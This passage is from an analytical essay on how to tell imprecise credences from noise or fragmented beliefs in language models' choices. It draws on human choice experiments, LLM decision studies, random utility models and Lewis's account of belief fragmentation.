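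Suppose a model has a single credence of 0.5 but makes mistakes near its break-even price. It buys 90 percent of the time at $0.35, 60 percent at $0.45, 40 percent at $0.55 and 10 percent at $0.65, and it makes no mistakes at the other six prices. If its mistakes are independent, about 72 percent of its patterns fit a single credence, which gives a score of 0.71. All of its patterns fit the band 0.35 to 0.65, so bands of up to four prices score 0.94. Selten's measure therefore scores the bands higher even though the model has a single credence and makes mistakes. Comparison with a random chooser can expose a theory that rules out almost nothing, but it is a poor way to decide between imprecise credences and noise.

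### The gap inside the band

Another test is to fit the representor to some of the model's choices and use it to predict others. An overfitted representor will predict these held-out choices poorly, because the interpreter couldn't adjust it to them.

Under the permissive rule, however, a representor makes no prediction at prices inside its band. Counting wrong predictions would favor the vacuous set, which is never wrong because it makes no prediction at any of the ten prices. The usual alternatives to counting errors need a probability for each choice, which the permissive rule doesn't supply. The interpreter has to add a further rule for choices inside the band, such as that the model tosses a coin or declines by default.

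The interpreter must also choose how to score the probabilities. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, report little agreement among researchers about which score to use. Some common scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a theory assigned to what happened. On these, a theory gets an infinitely bad score if something happens to which it assigned zero probability, so one purchase at $0.95 would give that score to every band that stops short of that price. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, shows that four desirable properties single out a less severe score based on squared errors. For a choice between buying and not buying, the penalty can be the square of the difference between the predicted probability of buying and the outcome, counted as 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

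The next table applies this penalty to new choices by the error-prone model with credence 0.5. An interpreter who had seen many of the model's earlier choices and insisted on fitting them all would have given it the band 0.35 to 0.65.

| Set and added rule | Predicted chance of buying at $0.35, $0.45, $0.55 and $0.65 | Average penalty over ten prices |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous set, coin toss | 0.5 at every price | 0.250 |
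| Band 0.35 to 0.65, declines by default | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.200 |
| Band 0.35 to 0.65, coin toss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Single credence of 0.5, no errors | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.100 |
| Band 0.45 to 0.55, coin toss | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.070 |
| Band 0.35 to 0.65, share of functions in favor | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.069 |

No prediction could have an average penalty below 0.066, because the choices are partly random. The band 0.35 to 0.65 appears three times in the table, and its penalty ranges from 0.069 to 0.200 depending on the added rule. Whether the band beats a single credence also depends on that rule.

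The rule in the last row assumes that the functions are spread evenly across the band and that the model buys at a rate equal to the share of functions that favor buying. It predicts very well, but mostly because of these assumptions rather than the set. A representor is a set of functions without weights. An interpreter who adds equal weights can average the functions into a single credence of 0.5. Exactly the same predictions follow if the model has one credence that shifts at random, by up to 0.15 in either direction, from one choice to the next.

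To measure what the set contributes, the interpreter can keep the added rule fixed and change only the set. If the rule is to toss a coin inside the band, narrowing the vacuous set to 0.35 to 0.65 reduces the penalty from 0.250 to 0.100, and narrowing it further to 0.45 to 0.55 reduces it to 0.070. These improvements come from the set, since the rule stayed the same. The smallest adequate band is wider than the one that predicts best with this rule, because the model sometimes declines at $0.35 and buys at $0.65. An interpreter who insists on fitting every past choice can therefore predict worse.

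Even so, the band 0.45 to 0.55 does better than the single credence only because tossing a coin near the break-even price roughly describes the model's errors. A fair comparison would also allow for some errors with the single credence.

Under the unanimity rule, every band predicts one response at every price, so the interpreter doesn't need to add another rule, and the prediction can be wrong.

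### Gift cards and the option to postpone

Economists have compared sets against single rankings in experiments on people. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) tests whether people have a complete ranking of their options or leave some pairs unranked. Part of the experiment appeared earlier in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021).

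The 273 participants each saw 50 menus. A menu listed two, three or four pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and participants could pick as many pairs as they liked. Of the participants, 138 had to pick at least one pair every time, while the other 135 could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone received one pair from a randomly drawn menu, plus some cash. Those who stuck to one of their earlier picks got £2.40, those who switched to a pair they hadn't picked got £1.20, and those who had postponed the choice got £2.10. Anyone who had picked every pair on the menu got one of them at random and £2.40.

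Gerasimou compared the choices with three models. In utility maximization, people have a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and pick whatever is at the top. In the other two models, the ranking may be incomplete. Under undominated choice, people pick every option that nothing else on the menu beats, much as under maximality. Under dominant choice, they pick an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Otherwise they postpone, much like an agent who refuses to answer under the unanimity rule.

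Gerasimou measured fit with a version of the Houtman-Maks count in which a choice can be partly mistaken. If a ranking puts two pairs joint first and a participant picks only one of them, this counts as half a mistake. The table shows how many participants were within five mistakes of a model over 50 choices, and which model came closest.

| Closest model | People who had to choose | People who could postpone |
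|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 61 | 30 |
| Undominated choice | 16 | 7 |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 |
| None within five mistakes | 61 | 61 |

Overall, 55 percent of participants fit one of the models well, 33 percent with a complete ranking and 22 percent with an incomplete one. Gerasimou credited utility maximization when it tied with another model, so an incomplete ranking counted only if it fit strictly better. Only 15 people fit any model perfectly. In two earlier experiments with real goods, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also found that when people could postpone choosing, dominant choice explained their behavior better than utility maximization did.

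Gerasimou also simulated 10,000 participants who chose at random. The closest of them was still almost 14 mistakes away from the nearest model. Gerasimou checked the dominant choice model further, because someone who often postpones makes fewer choices that could conflict. For each of the 37 people in the dominant choice group, Gerasimou simulated another 10,000 random choosers who postponed at exactly the same menus. All 37 people fit the model better than at least 97.5 percent of their simulated counterparts, usually by a wide margin.

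Selten's measure gives a less favorable result for utility maximization. The area is close to zero because almost no random chooser makes perfectly consistent picks, but few people make them either. A theory that rules out nearly every pattern of choices can therefore still score badly if a perfect fit is required. The score was 0.04 for people who had to choose and 0.13 for the picks of people who could postpone. Allowing five mistakes raised the score for people who had to choose to 0.51.

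The results from splitting the data are the least favorable to incomplete rankings. Gerasimou fitted the models separately to each person's first and last 25 choices. Among the people who had to choose and whose choices fit some model well, 65 percent had the same best-fitting model in both halves and overall. Among those who could postpone choosing, only 20 percent did. Another 23 percent of this group switched from an incomplete ranking in the first half to utility maximization in the second. Gerasimou suggests that they may have learned their preferences along the way. That is plausible, but the first half was still often a poor guide to which model would fit the second. This is also a weaker test than predicting held-out choices, because Gerasimou refitted the models to each half.

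The dominant choice model distinguishes indifference from an inability to compare. It treats people as indifferent between two options if they always pick or reject them together, and as unable to compare them if they never pick either when both are on the menu. Of the 37 people whose choices best fit this model, 30 were indifferent between some options and unable to compare others. The undominated choice model cannot reliably separate the two, because any behavior that fits a ranking with both indifference and incomparable options also fits a ranking with incomparable options but without any indifference.

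These gaps concern tastes, not probabilities. Nobody in the experiment was unsure what a gift card would pay.

### Investing with unknown odds

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) directly compares single and multiple probability functions, using data from a 2014 study by Ahn and colleagues. In that study, 154 people each made 50 investment choices, dividing a budget among three assets whose prices varied from round to round. Each asset paid out in one of three states. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two.

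The researchers gave every participant a score from 0 to 1 for consistency with each type of theory. A score of 0.9 means the choices fit the theory once we assume the participant wasted up to 10 percent of each budget. The researchers assumed nothing about the shape of anyone's utility function except that it was continuous and increased with money.

| Type of theory | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
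|---|---|
| Expected utility with one probability function | 28.6% |
| Any theory in a broad class with one probability function | 44.8% |
| Any theory in a broad class with several probability functions | 68.2% |

The difference between 28.6 and 68.2 percent overstates the effect of the extra probability functions. Both broad classes also drop the requirement that people maximize expected utility, so the fairer comparison is between 44.8 and 68.2 percent, which is still a large gap. One participant bought almost equal amounts of the two uncertain assets in nearly every round, whatever the prices, so it barely mattered to them which of the unknown probabilities was higher. They scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.93 for several probability functions.

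Only one person's choices exactly fit the broad class with several functions, and no one's exactly fit either of the theories with one function. Only 20 people met even the basic requirement that choices come from some consistent ranking of investments.

Every theory with one probability function also belongs to the class that allows several, so nobody's score can fall when we move to the larger class. Some of the gain might therefore come from flexibility alone. To check, Dembo and colleagues simulated people whose choices were random but constrained to fit one function as closely as real participants' choices did. Allowing several functions raised real people's scores more than simulated people's at every level of consistency. Several functions evidently explain real people's departures from a single function better than they explain random errors of the same size.

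This benchmark is much more demanding than coin tossing, because the simulated people already come close to having a single probability function. It still assumes that their errors have no pattern. A participant who liked to treat the two unfamiliar assets alike would also be better described by the larger class, whether or not they had an imprecise credence.

The researchers also tried other single probability functions. Their original function gives each state a probability of 1/3, and an uneven split between the two uncertain states might have fitted better. On average, an even split was about the best, so a poor choice of function doesn't explain the gap.

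The 68.2 percent figure is a ceiling for a whole class of theories with several functions, so no specific theory in that class can exceed it. Dembo and colleagues tested one that adds a single number to expected utility, for the extra weight a person gives to the worse of two uncertain outcomes. Under this theory, 39.6 percent of people scored above 0.9, fewer than under the broad class with one function. At a threshold of 0.8 it did better than that class, with 83.1 percent compared to 76.6 percent. Participants split almost evenly between those it explained better and those one function explained better. At the highest levels of consistency, then, much of the advantage of using several functions disappears once the theory has to specify how people use them.

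A matching experiment raises a further doubt. Its 168 participants made the same kind of choices but knew that every state had a probability of 1/3. If unknown odds made people's credences imprecise, we might expect theories with one function to fit worse when the odds were unknown. The researchers found no significant difference. They don't report how well theories with several functions fit the choices made with known odds, which would be a useful control. If treating two of the three states as uncertain improved the fit just as much for people who knew all the odds, the improvement would have little to do with imprecise credences.

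### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Neither experiment involved AI. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' choices fit the probabilities they report. It used four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, assessing children with a fever, and assessing children with persistent crying. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since overtaken all of these models.

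For each task, the researchers ran 200 cases five times each. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers assumed only that utility depends on the action and on whether the patient actually has the condition. They allowed for random error and a tendency to overweight or underweight some probabilities.

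Their main test is whether a model's actions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30 percent chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. If it diagnoses the illness in 20 of the 30 ill patients but only 10 of the 70 healthy ones, it can tell the patients apart better than its stated probabilities suggest. No agent that really gave every patient a probability of 30 percent would act this way, whatever its utilities, because it would have no basis for treating the ill patients differently.

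All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed this test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained two programs to predict the model's action and compared them on held-out cases. One program used only the model's stated probability, and the other also used the patient's true condition. Adding the true condition improved predictions by as much as 23 percent in one combination, but by less than 1 percent or not at all in several others. When both programs also had the patient's details, most of the improvements shrank, though 12 of the 16 remained statistically significant. The stated probabilities were therefore often nearly, but not fully, sufficient for predicting what a model would do.

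Passing would have proved little. A model that reported random numbers and chose random actions would pass, since its actions would contain no information about the patient.

A second test is whether choices move in one direction as the stated probability rises. If a model becomes more likely to diagnose a condition, relative to ruling it out, as the probability rises from 20 to 40 percent, it shouldn't become less likely to do so as the probability rises from 40 to 60 percent. When diagnosing was compared with ruling out, only Llama on the diabetes task failed. When either was compared with deferring, there were significant failures in 8 of the 16 combinations, though none for GPT-5 with high reasoning. This test needs the extra assumption that the option to defer doesn't affect how often the model picks one diagnosis relative to the other.

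The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were stable. Repeating the same prompt changed the answers by about 10 percentage points on average. Telling the models how their estimates would be scored changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers by only slightly more than repetition did, but it changed Llama's by more than 20 points. If an interpreter treats either kind of spread as a band of credences, that band still has to predict what the model does.

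We might expect failures that involve deferring if a model had imprecise credences and followed the unanimity rule. The model could state the same probability for two patients but have bands of different widths for them, and it would defer only when the band included its threshold for acting, so the stated probability would predict deferral poorly. But the same failures could arise because the model reports its credence badly or defers for unrelated reasons, and an interpreter who chose the widths after seeing which cases the model deferred could fit all of these failures.

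Researchers could test this with a method based on Yamin and colleagues' work. They could ask a model for a range as well as a single probability, in a separate conversation from the one in which it acts. They could then train one program to predict deferral from the stated probability and the patient's details, and another from the same information plus the width of the range. If the widths didn't improve predictions for held-out patients, there would be no reason to use them to explain why the model deferred.

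## Does the set predict better than one credence plus noise?

It is fairer to compare a band with a single credence that allows for error, since a band can easily beat a single credence that has to explain every choice perfectly. In a simple noise model, the chance that the language model buys the ticket on R falls smoothly as the price rises, and is 50 percent where the price equals its credence. One standard formula for the chance of buying at price *p* is 1/(1 + e^(−(*c* − *p*)/*s*)), where *c* is the credence and *s* sets the size of the errors. If *s* is near zero, the language model buys at every price below *c* and at none above it, while if *s* is very large, it buys about half the time at any price.

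The table compares two versions of this model, both with a credence of 0.5, to the band 0.35 to 0.65 under the permissive rule.

| Price | Small errors (*s* = 0.05) | Large errors (*s* = 0.20) | Band 0.35 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | over 99.9% | 90% | always buys |
| $0.15 | 99.9% | 85% | always buys |
| $0.25 | 99% | 78% | always buys |
| $0.35 | 95% | 68% | any frequency |
| $0.45 | 73% | 56% | any frequency |
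| $0.55 | 27% | 44% | any frequency |
| $0.65 | 5% | 32% | any frequency |
| $0.75 | 1% | 22% | never buys |
| $0.85 | 0.1% | 15% | never buys |
| $0.95 | under 0.1% | 10% | never buys |

With small errors, the noise model is hard to tell apart from the band. A model with these errors has about an even chance of buying every time in 100 offers at $0.25, so an experimenter would often see reliable choices up to $0.25, mixed choices from $0.35 to $0.65, and reliable choices from $0.75 up. Larger errors look like a wider band. The original puzzle, a single purchase at $0.65 and a single decline at $0.35, would happen about once in 445 tries with small errors and about once in 10 with large ones.

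An interpreter who increases *s* whenever a choice doesn't fit can therefore be criticized in the same way as one who keeps adding functions. But the noise model assigns a probability to every choice, so an error term that is too large worsens its score. If the AI's errors are small, assuming large ones raises the average squared penalty from 0.050 to 0.086. The noise model also never predicts more purchases at a higher price, whereas the band permits 30 purchases out of 100 at $0.45 and 70 out of 100 at $0.55.

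### Tests that could separate them

Philosophers distinguish indifference from imprecision by slightly improving one option, and the same test works on how often a model buys. Under the noise model with small errors, cutting the price from $0.45 to $0.44 raises the chance of buying from 73 to 77 percent. If the model's probability functions still disagree about buying after the one-cent cut, the frequency need not change. An experimenter would need about 2,100 offers at each price to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. For a five-cent cut, a little over 100 offers at each price would be enough.

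If the frequency doesn't shift as the price changes, that counts against the noise model. A shift doesn't count against the band, though, because the permissive rule allows any frequency inside it. The test can support the band only if someone who favors it predicts in advance that the frequency will stay flat. Even then, a mixture of two precise credences could explain the flat frequency. If the model buys 60 percent of the time at every price from $0.35 to $0.65, it may have a credence above 0.65 on 60 percent of occasions and below 0.35 on the rest.

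Raising the stakes can help identify where the errors come from. Suppose the ticket pays $100 and costs $45, so that buying is worth $5 at a credence of 0.5 instead of five cents. If the model misjudges the value of each bet by a few cents, its choices should become almost perfectly reliable. But higher stakes won't reduce the inconsistency if the model has probability functions that assign different values to R, or if it has one credence that varies by a few percentage points between conversations. The test therefore cannot distinguish a band of credences from a single credence that varies. The dollars are also usually imaginary, and a model may ignore the amount.

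Giving the model more time to reason should remove careless slips without adding to its thin evidence about R. If the range of prices at which the model wavers then shrinks toward a single price, noise is the better explanation. If the range stays the same, the set of credences gains some support, but only a little, because random word choices in the reasoning could lead the model to different arguments in different runs and make it waver.

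Lowering the sampling temperature does little to show whether a model has a single credence or a band. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and lowering the temperature favors the tokens with the highest scores. A model that buys 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 buys 98 percent of the time at 0.1, whatever the scores represent. Wavering that disappears at low temperature came from sampling, but a model with a band could also waver this way if its scores for two permissible options were slightly unequal. Varying the wording at temperature zero is more useful, because a model with a single credence should stop buying at nearly the same price each time.

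### Reading the probabilities directly

With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer from the logits instead of making the 2,100 offers. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* how this fits a noise model. Choosing a token at a given temperature is mathematically the same as adding an independent random error to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. Each error is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, and then multiplied by the temperature. A one-token choice therefore fits a random utility model, in which each option's utility has a random part and the agent takes the option with the highest total.

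Within one prompt, a random utility model can fit any probabilities a language model could give its tokens, because some set of logits produces them. Saying that the language model's choices fit a random utility model is then as uninformative as saying that they fit the vacuous set. The claim becomes testable when we require the utilities to stay the same across prompts.

Buchanan and Foster tested this in seven open-weight and five proprietary models. The prompts offered investment portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every model was more likely to choose the portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Preferences were also mostly transitive. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in at least 95.7 percent of cases for eleven models and in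 85.7 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Irrelevant features of the prompt mattered much more. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95 percent of the probability on one letter, whereas a noise model predicts an even split between the letters. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the odds between the original pair in every model.

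A preference for answers in one position can look just like a band. Suppose a model has a single credence of 0.5 but adds 16 cents to the value of whichever answer the prompt lists first. At temperature zero, it buys at prices up to $0.66 when buying is listed first, and only up to $0.34 when buying is listed second. If the experimenter varies the order, this model may buy at $0.65 and decline at $0.35, with no imprecision or random error. If the order never varies, its choices look perfectly reliable but imply a credence of 0.66 or 0.34 instead of 0.5.

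Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the two logit differences so that the position bonus cancelled out. A single formula that rewards return and penalizes risk then explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the open-weight models. This supports the single-utility reading, but the prompts gave the returns and risks, so the models had no uncertain proposition like R to judge. Testing the ticket example this way would show whether the corrected difference falls steadily with price, as one credence predicts, or stays near zero over a wide range of prices.

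### One score for each option

Most research on the preferences of language models assumes some version of the noise reading. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which each outcome's utility varies at random around an average according to a normal distribution. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average utilities μ(*x*) and μ(*y*) and standard deviations σ(*x*) and σ(*y*), the chance of choosing *x* is

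Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ),

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the standard normal curve. If *x* is ahead by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92 percent.

This statistical model fitted the choices of more capable AI models better. In the largest ones, the chance that three randomly selected comparisons formed a cycle, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, fell below 1 percent. Such models evidently have fairly orderly preferences, but the method could hardly have revealed a gap in those preferences, because the prompts required an answer of A or B and the researchers pooled the answers from both orders. An AI model that always answers A then appears to choose each outcome half the time, as does one that is indifferent between the outcomes or unable to compare them. In the fitted utilities, all three cases appear as a close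 contest or a large random error.

### Fifty cities, fifty isotopes

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) directly tested the assumption of one ranking plus noise. They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks of 50 items each. Two factual tasks asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which of two people a runaway car should hit.

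Each task has 1,225 possible pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. In the joke task, for instance, two versions told the model that it was a comedian and two didn't, and the two versions in each group worded the question differently. The researchers labeled the options with random letters, required the models to choose, and discarded any answer that didn't name one of the two letters.

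Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. For example, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because A must be further ahead of C than of B, and a wider lead should produce fewer mistakes.

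To measure how badly the models broke this condition, the researchers ranked the items by how often each model chose them. They calculated the average shortfall across all groups of three items and compared it with 1,000 datasets simulated from a flexible noise model, in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on how far apart they are in that ranking. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases. They remained so when the researchers kept the prompt and the order fixed, so pooling different wordings and orders doesn't explain them. GPT-OSS 20B even produced a cycle, in which it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

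The researchers next fitted a mixture of rankings with up to five components. Each component has its own score for every item and its own weight, which is the chance that it produces a given answer. Within a component, some answers are fair coin tosses and the rest favor the item with the higher score. The researchers summarized the weights as an effective number of components, which is 2 for two equally weighted components and about 1.4 for a split of 90 to 10 percent.

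The next table shows the results for the factual tasks. The excess shortfall is the real shortfall minus the simulated one, in percentage points, and the table gives its median over the eight combinations of prompt and order.

| Model | Cities: components | Cities: excess shortfall | Half-lives: components | Half-lives: excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 1.7 | 4.08 | 2.1 |
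| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.7 | 1.99 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 3.0 | 4.48 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 0.02 | 2.97 | not given |

The number of components ranged from 1 to 3.49 for jokes and from 1 to 4.89 for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B had about three components for jokes but only one for the dilemmas, a ranking that favored protecting children and pregnant women. Both tasks concern values or taste, so a second ranking doesn't suggest a second credence. The factual tasks are more relevant, because choosing the larger of two cities depends on a belief about their populations.

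Denver is the clearest example. It is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek's components, with weights of 29 and 12 percent, rank it third, nearly level with New York. The component with the most weight ranks it 41st. If these were the only components and there were no other errors, DeepSeek would choose Denver about 41 percent of the time against almost any city between those two ranks. A single ranking with evenly distributed errors instead predicts that DeepSeek would choose Denver more often as the other city gets smaller.

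Comparisons involving Denver also broke strong stochastic transitivity in 13.8 percent of groups of three, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives DeepSeek's overall rate on the city task as 42 percent, so the contrast between Denver and other cities is more informative than either rate. Qwen 2.5 had similar trouble placing Louisville. The researchers call this structured confusion because the errors concentrate on particular items.

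To check for overfitting, the researchers divided the pairs into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted how often the language model would choose each item in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, including when the single ranking also allowed for coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

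That last result weakens the Denver example. On the city task, the fitted mixture had several components for four of the seven models, but dividing the answers among the components improved predictions only slightly. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to models having close to one component on these tasks, which doesn't match their own counts for cities.

### Which noise models fail?

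Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is too broad. It holds when the errors are independent and identically distributed, so that an error in one option's score tells us nothing about the others and every option is equally prone to error. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that both requirements matter, and give the example of Efron's dice:

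- Die A has four sides marked 4 and two marked 0.
- Die B has 3 on every side.
- Die C has two sides marked 6 and four marked 2.
- Die D has three sides marked 5 and three marked 1.

If the higher roll wins, die A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each roll is an independent random utility, yet the preferences form a cycle because some dice vary much more than others.

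Mazeika and colleagues also let each outcome have its own standard deviation, so their model can violate strong stochastic transitivity, although it cannot produce a cycle like the one with the dice. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The model predicts that B is chosen over C 92 percent of the time, but A over C only 69 percent of the time. Failing the test therefore rules out a single ranking with the same kind of independent error on every item, but not the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

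If Denver's average score were a little below the middle and its errors were very large, it would win somewhat less than half the time against large and small cities alike. A single ranking with unusually large errors for Denver might therefore explain DeepSeek's answers about as well as several rankings do. Chawla and colleagues did not include such a model in their held-out comparison.

Even a mixture of rankings is a random utility model in the general sense. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) defines a random utility model as a collection of utility functions with positive weights that add up to 1, where the chance of choosing an option is the total weight of the functions that rank it first. The mixture differs from ordinary noise because the scores of all the items change together when a different component produces the answer, so their errors are correlated.

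Other kinds of correlation could have similar effects. For example, a model might overestimate every city with a famous sports team, but only on some occasions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separately identify correlated noise. The method uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, so the data don't link one answer to another or show that two answers came from the same component.

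Some pairs may also be harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) studies how to distinguish this from a mixture of consistent choosers in data on people. Suppose a group chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 60 percent of the time. One person who finds A and C hard to compare could choose like this, but no mixture of consistent choosers could. If 90 percent of them rank A above B and 90 percent rank B above C, at least 80 percent must do both, and therefore rank A above C. Si shows that the same limit applies when each chooser also makes ordinary errors.

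Suppose A is ranked above B two-thirds of the time, B above C two-thirds of the time, and C above A two-thirds of the time. A mixture of three equally common rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) produces this pattern, but a single ranking with some difficult comparisons cannot. In two experiments with people, on snacks and on the similarity of images, Si found that mixtures explained the failures of strong stochastic transitivity better than difficult comparisons did. Researchers could run the same check on the city and isotope data, where frequencies of 90, 90 and 60 percent within a group of three would count against a mixture of any number of rankings.

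The table gives another reason to doubt that several rankings are the whole explanation. A fitted model with one component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it cannot account for any real violations. Yet for half-lives, OLMo has one component and the largest excess shortfall in the table, and both Gemma models have one component and larger shortfalls than DeepSeek, which has about four. Something other than a mixture must be disturbing these answers. Qwen 3.6's shortfall for cities is statistically significant, but the excess is only 0.02 percentage points, which could easily come from the test's approximation to the items' true scores.

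### The weights do the predicting

Even if these doubts were unfounded and several rankings did predict better than one ranking with any plausible kind of noise, the better predictions would come from a weighted mixture, and a representor has no weights. DeepSeek's components predict that it will choose Denver over a typical mid-sized city about 41 percent of the time only because those that rank Denver third have a combined weight of 41 percent. Without the weights, the same rankings imply only that either choice is permissible, which fits any frequency from 0 to 100 percent.

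Averaging the components by their weights also gives a single credence. If each component is certain of its own ranking, that credence is 0.41 that Denver is the larger city. A system with this credence that always picked the more probable answer would name the other city every time, so the average doesn't explain why DeepSeek's answers vary. Explaining the variation requires an account of what selects a component on each occasion, which a set of functions doesn't provide either. Whether the components correspond to different contexts is a separate question.

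There is also no independent evidence that the components exist. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if several rankings produced their answers, and suggest looking for traces of these rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. In simulated data, their method recovered up to four components well and five less well, and several of the reported counts are close to the maximum of five. Four of the counts, including Qwen 3.6's for half-lives, come from fits that failed the researchers' own reliability checks. All seven models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more orderly as models grow.

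A more direct test of imprecise credences would let the models decline to answer, as Mahajan and colleagues did, but only by saying that they cannot decide. If DeepSeek has a wide band for Denver's population and follows the unanimity rule, it should decline most comparisons involving Denver, even with cities of very different sizes, and few others. If it has one noisy ranking and declines only close calls, it should decline mainly when the two cities are close together in that ranking. The experimenter could estimate the band from Denver's comparisons with half the cities, then predict which comparisons with the other half the model will decline.

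## Could the system hold different beliefs in different contexts instead?

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so at most two of the three beliefs could be true. Lewis explains in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that his beliefs had split into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment included the belief about the street, another included the belief about the railroad, and both included the belief that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three together, because no fragment included all three. Once he noticed the problem, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran northeast–southwest.

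Lewis holds that something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. This resembles the permissive rule, but Lewis adds that the situation determines which fragment is active.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person would behave. When Lewis is walking along Nassau Street and someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street. When he is asked on the train, he points along the tracks. He is confident both times, and each answer fits a consistent map of Princeton. Egan suggests representing beliefs like these with pairs, each containing a credence function and the type of context in which it guides behavior. A set of credence functions alone could not distinguish Lewis from someone who uses the same two maps in the opposite contexts.

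A fragment can also make information available for one task and not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H but, if asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, immediately replies that she lives there. They represent people like Jack with an "access table", which lists the information a person can use in each kind of choice situation. In another example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but, working with a sketch artist, confidently describes a fat man with no beard. If we called the witness highly uncertain about the beard, or assigned the witness a wide band of credences about it, we would wrongly expect hesitation.

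The idea suits language models well. A model usually starts a conversation with no record of its other conversations, so it cannot detect conflicts between its answers. It has also learned from text by people who disagree, and a prompt's wording, assigned role and task can all affect which opinions the model expresses. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a split much like Jack's. Telling smaller models a rate changed the estimates they reported but not how they continued a sequence, while showing them a record of outcomes did the reverse. The split narrowed in larger models.

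### The forecaster and the adviser

Suppose a model acts on a credence of 0.65 in R when the prompt calls it a forecaster, and on 0.35 when the prompt calls it an adviser. When buying and declining are equally good, it buys as a forecaster and declines as an adviser. An experimenter offers it the ticket 100 times at each price, 50 times in each role.

| Price of the ticket | As a forecaster | As an adviser | Both roles pooled |
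|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 to $0.25 | always buys | always buys | buys 100% of the time |
| $0.35 to $0.65 | always buys | never buys | buys 50% of the time |
| $0.75 to $0.95 | never buys | never buys | never buys |

Anyone who sees only the pooled results will infer a band from 0.35 to 0.65, although within each role the model chooses consistently at every price. The 50 percent arises because the experimenter used the two roles equally often. If 80 percent of the prompts had used the forecaster role, it would be 80 percent. Averaging the two credences also misdescribes the model, because it never acts on a credence of 0.5.

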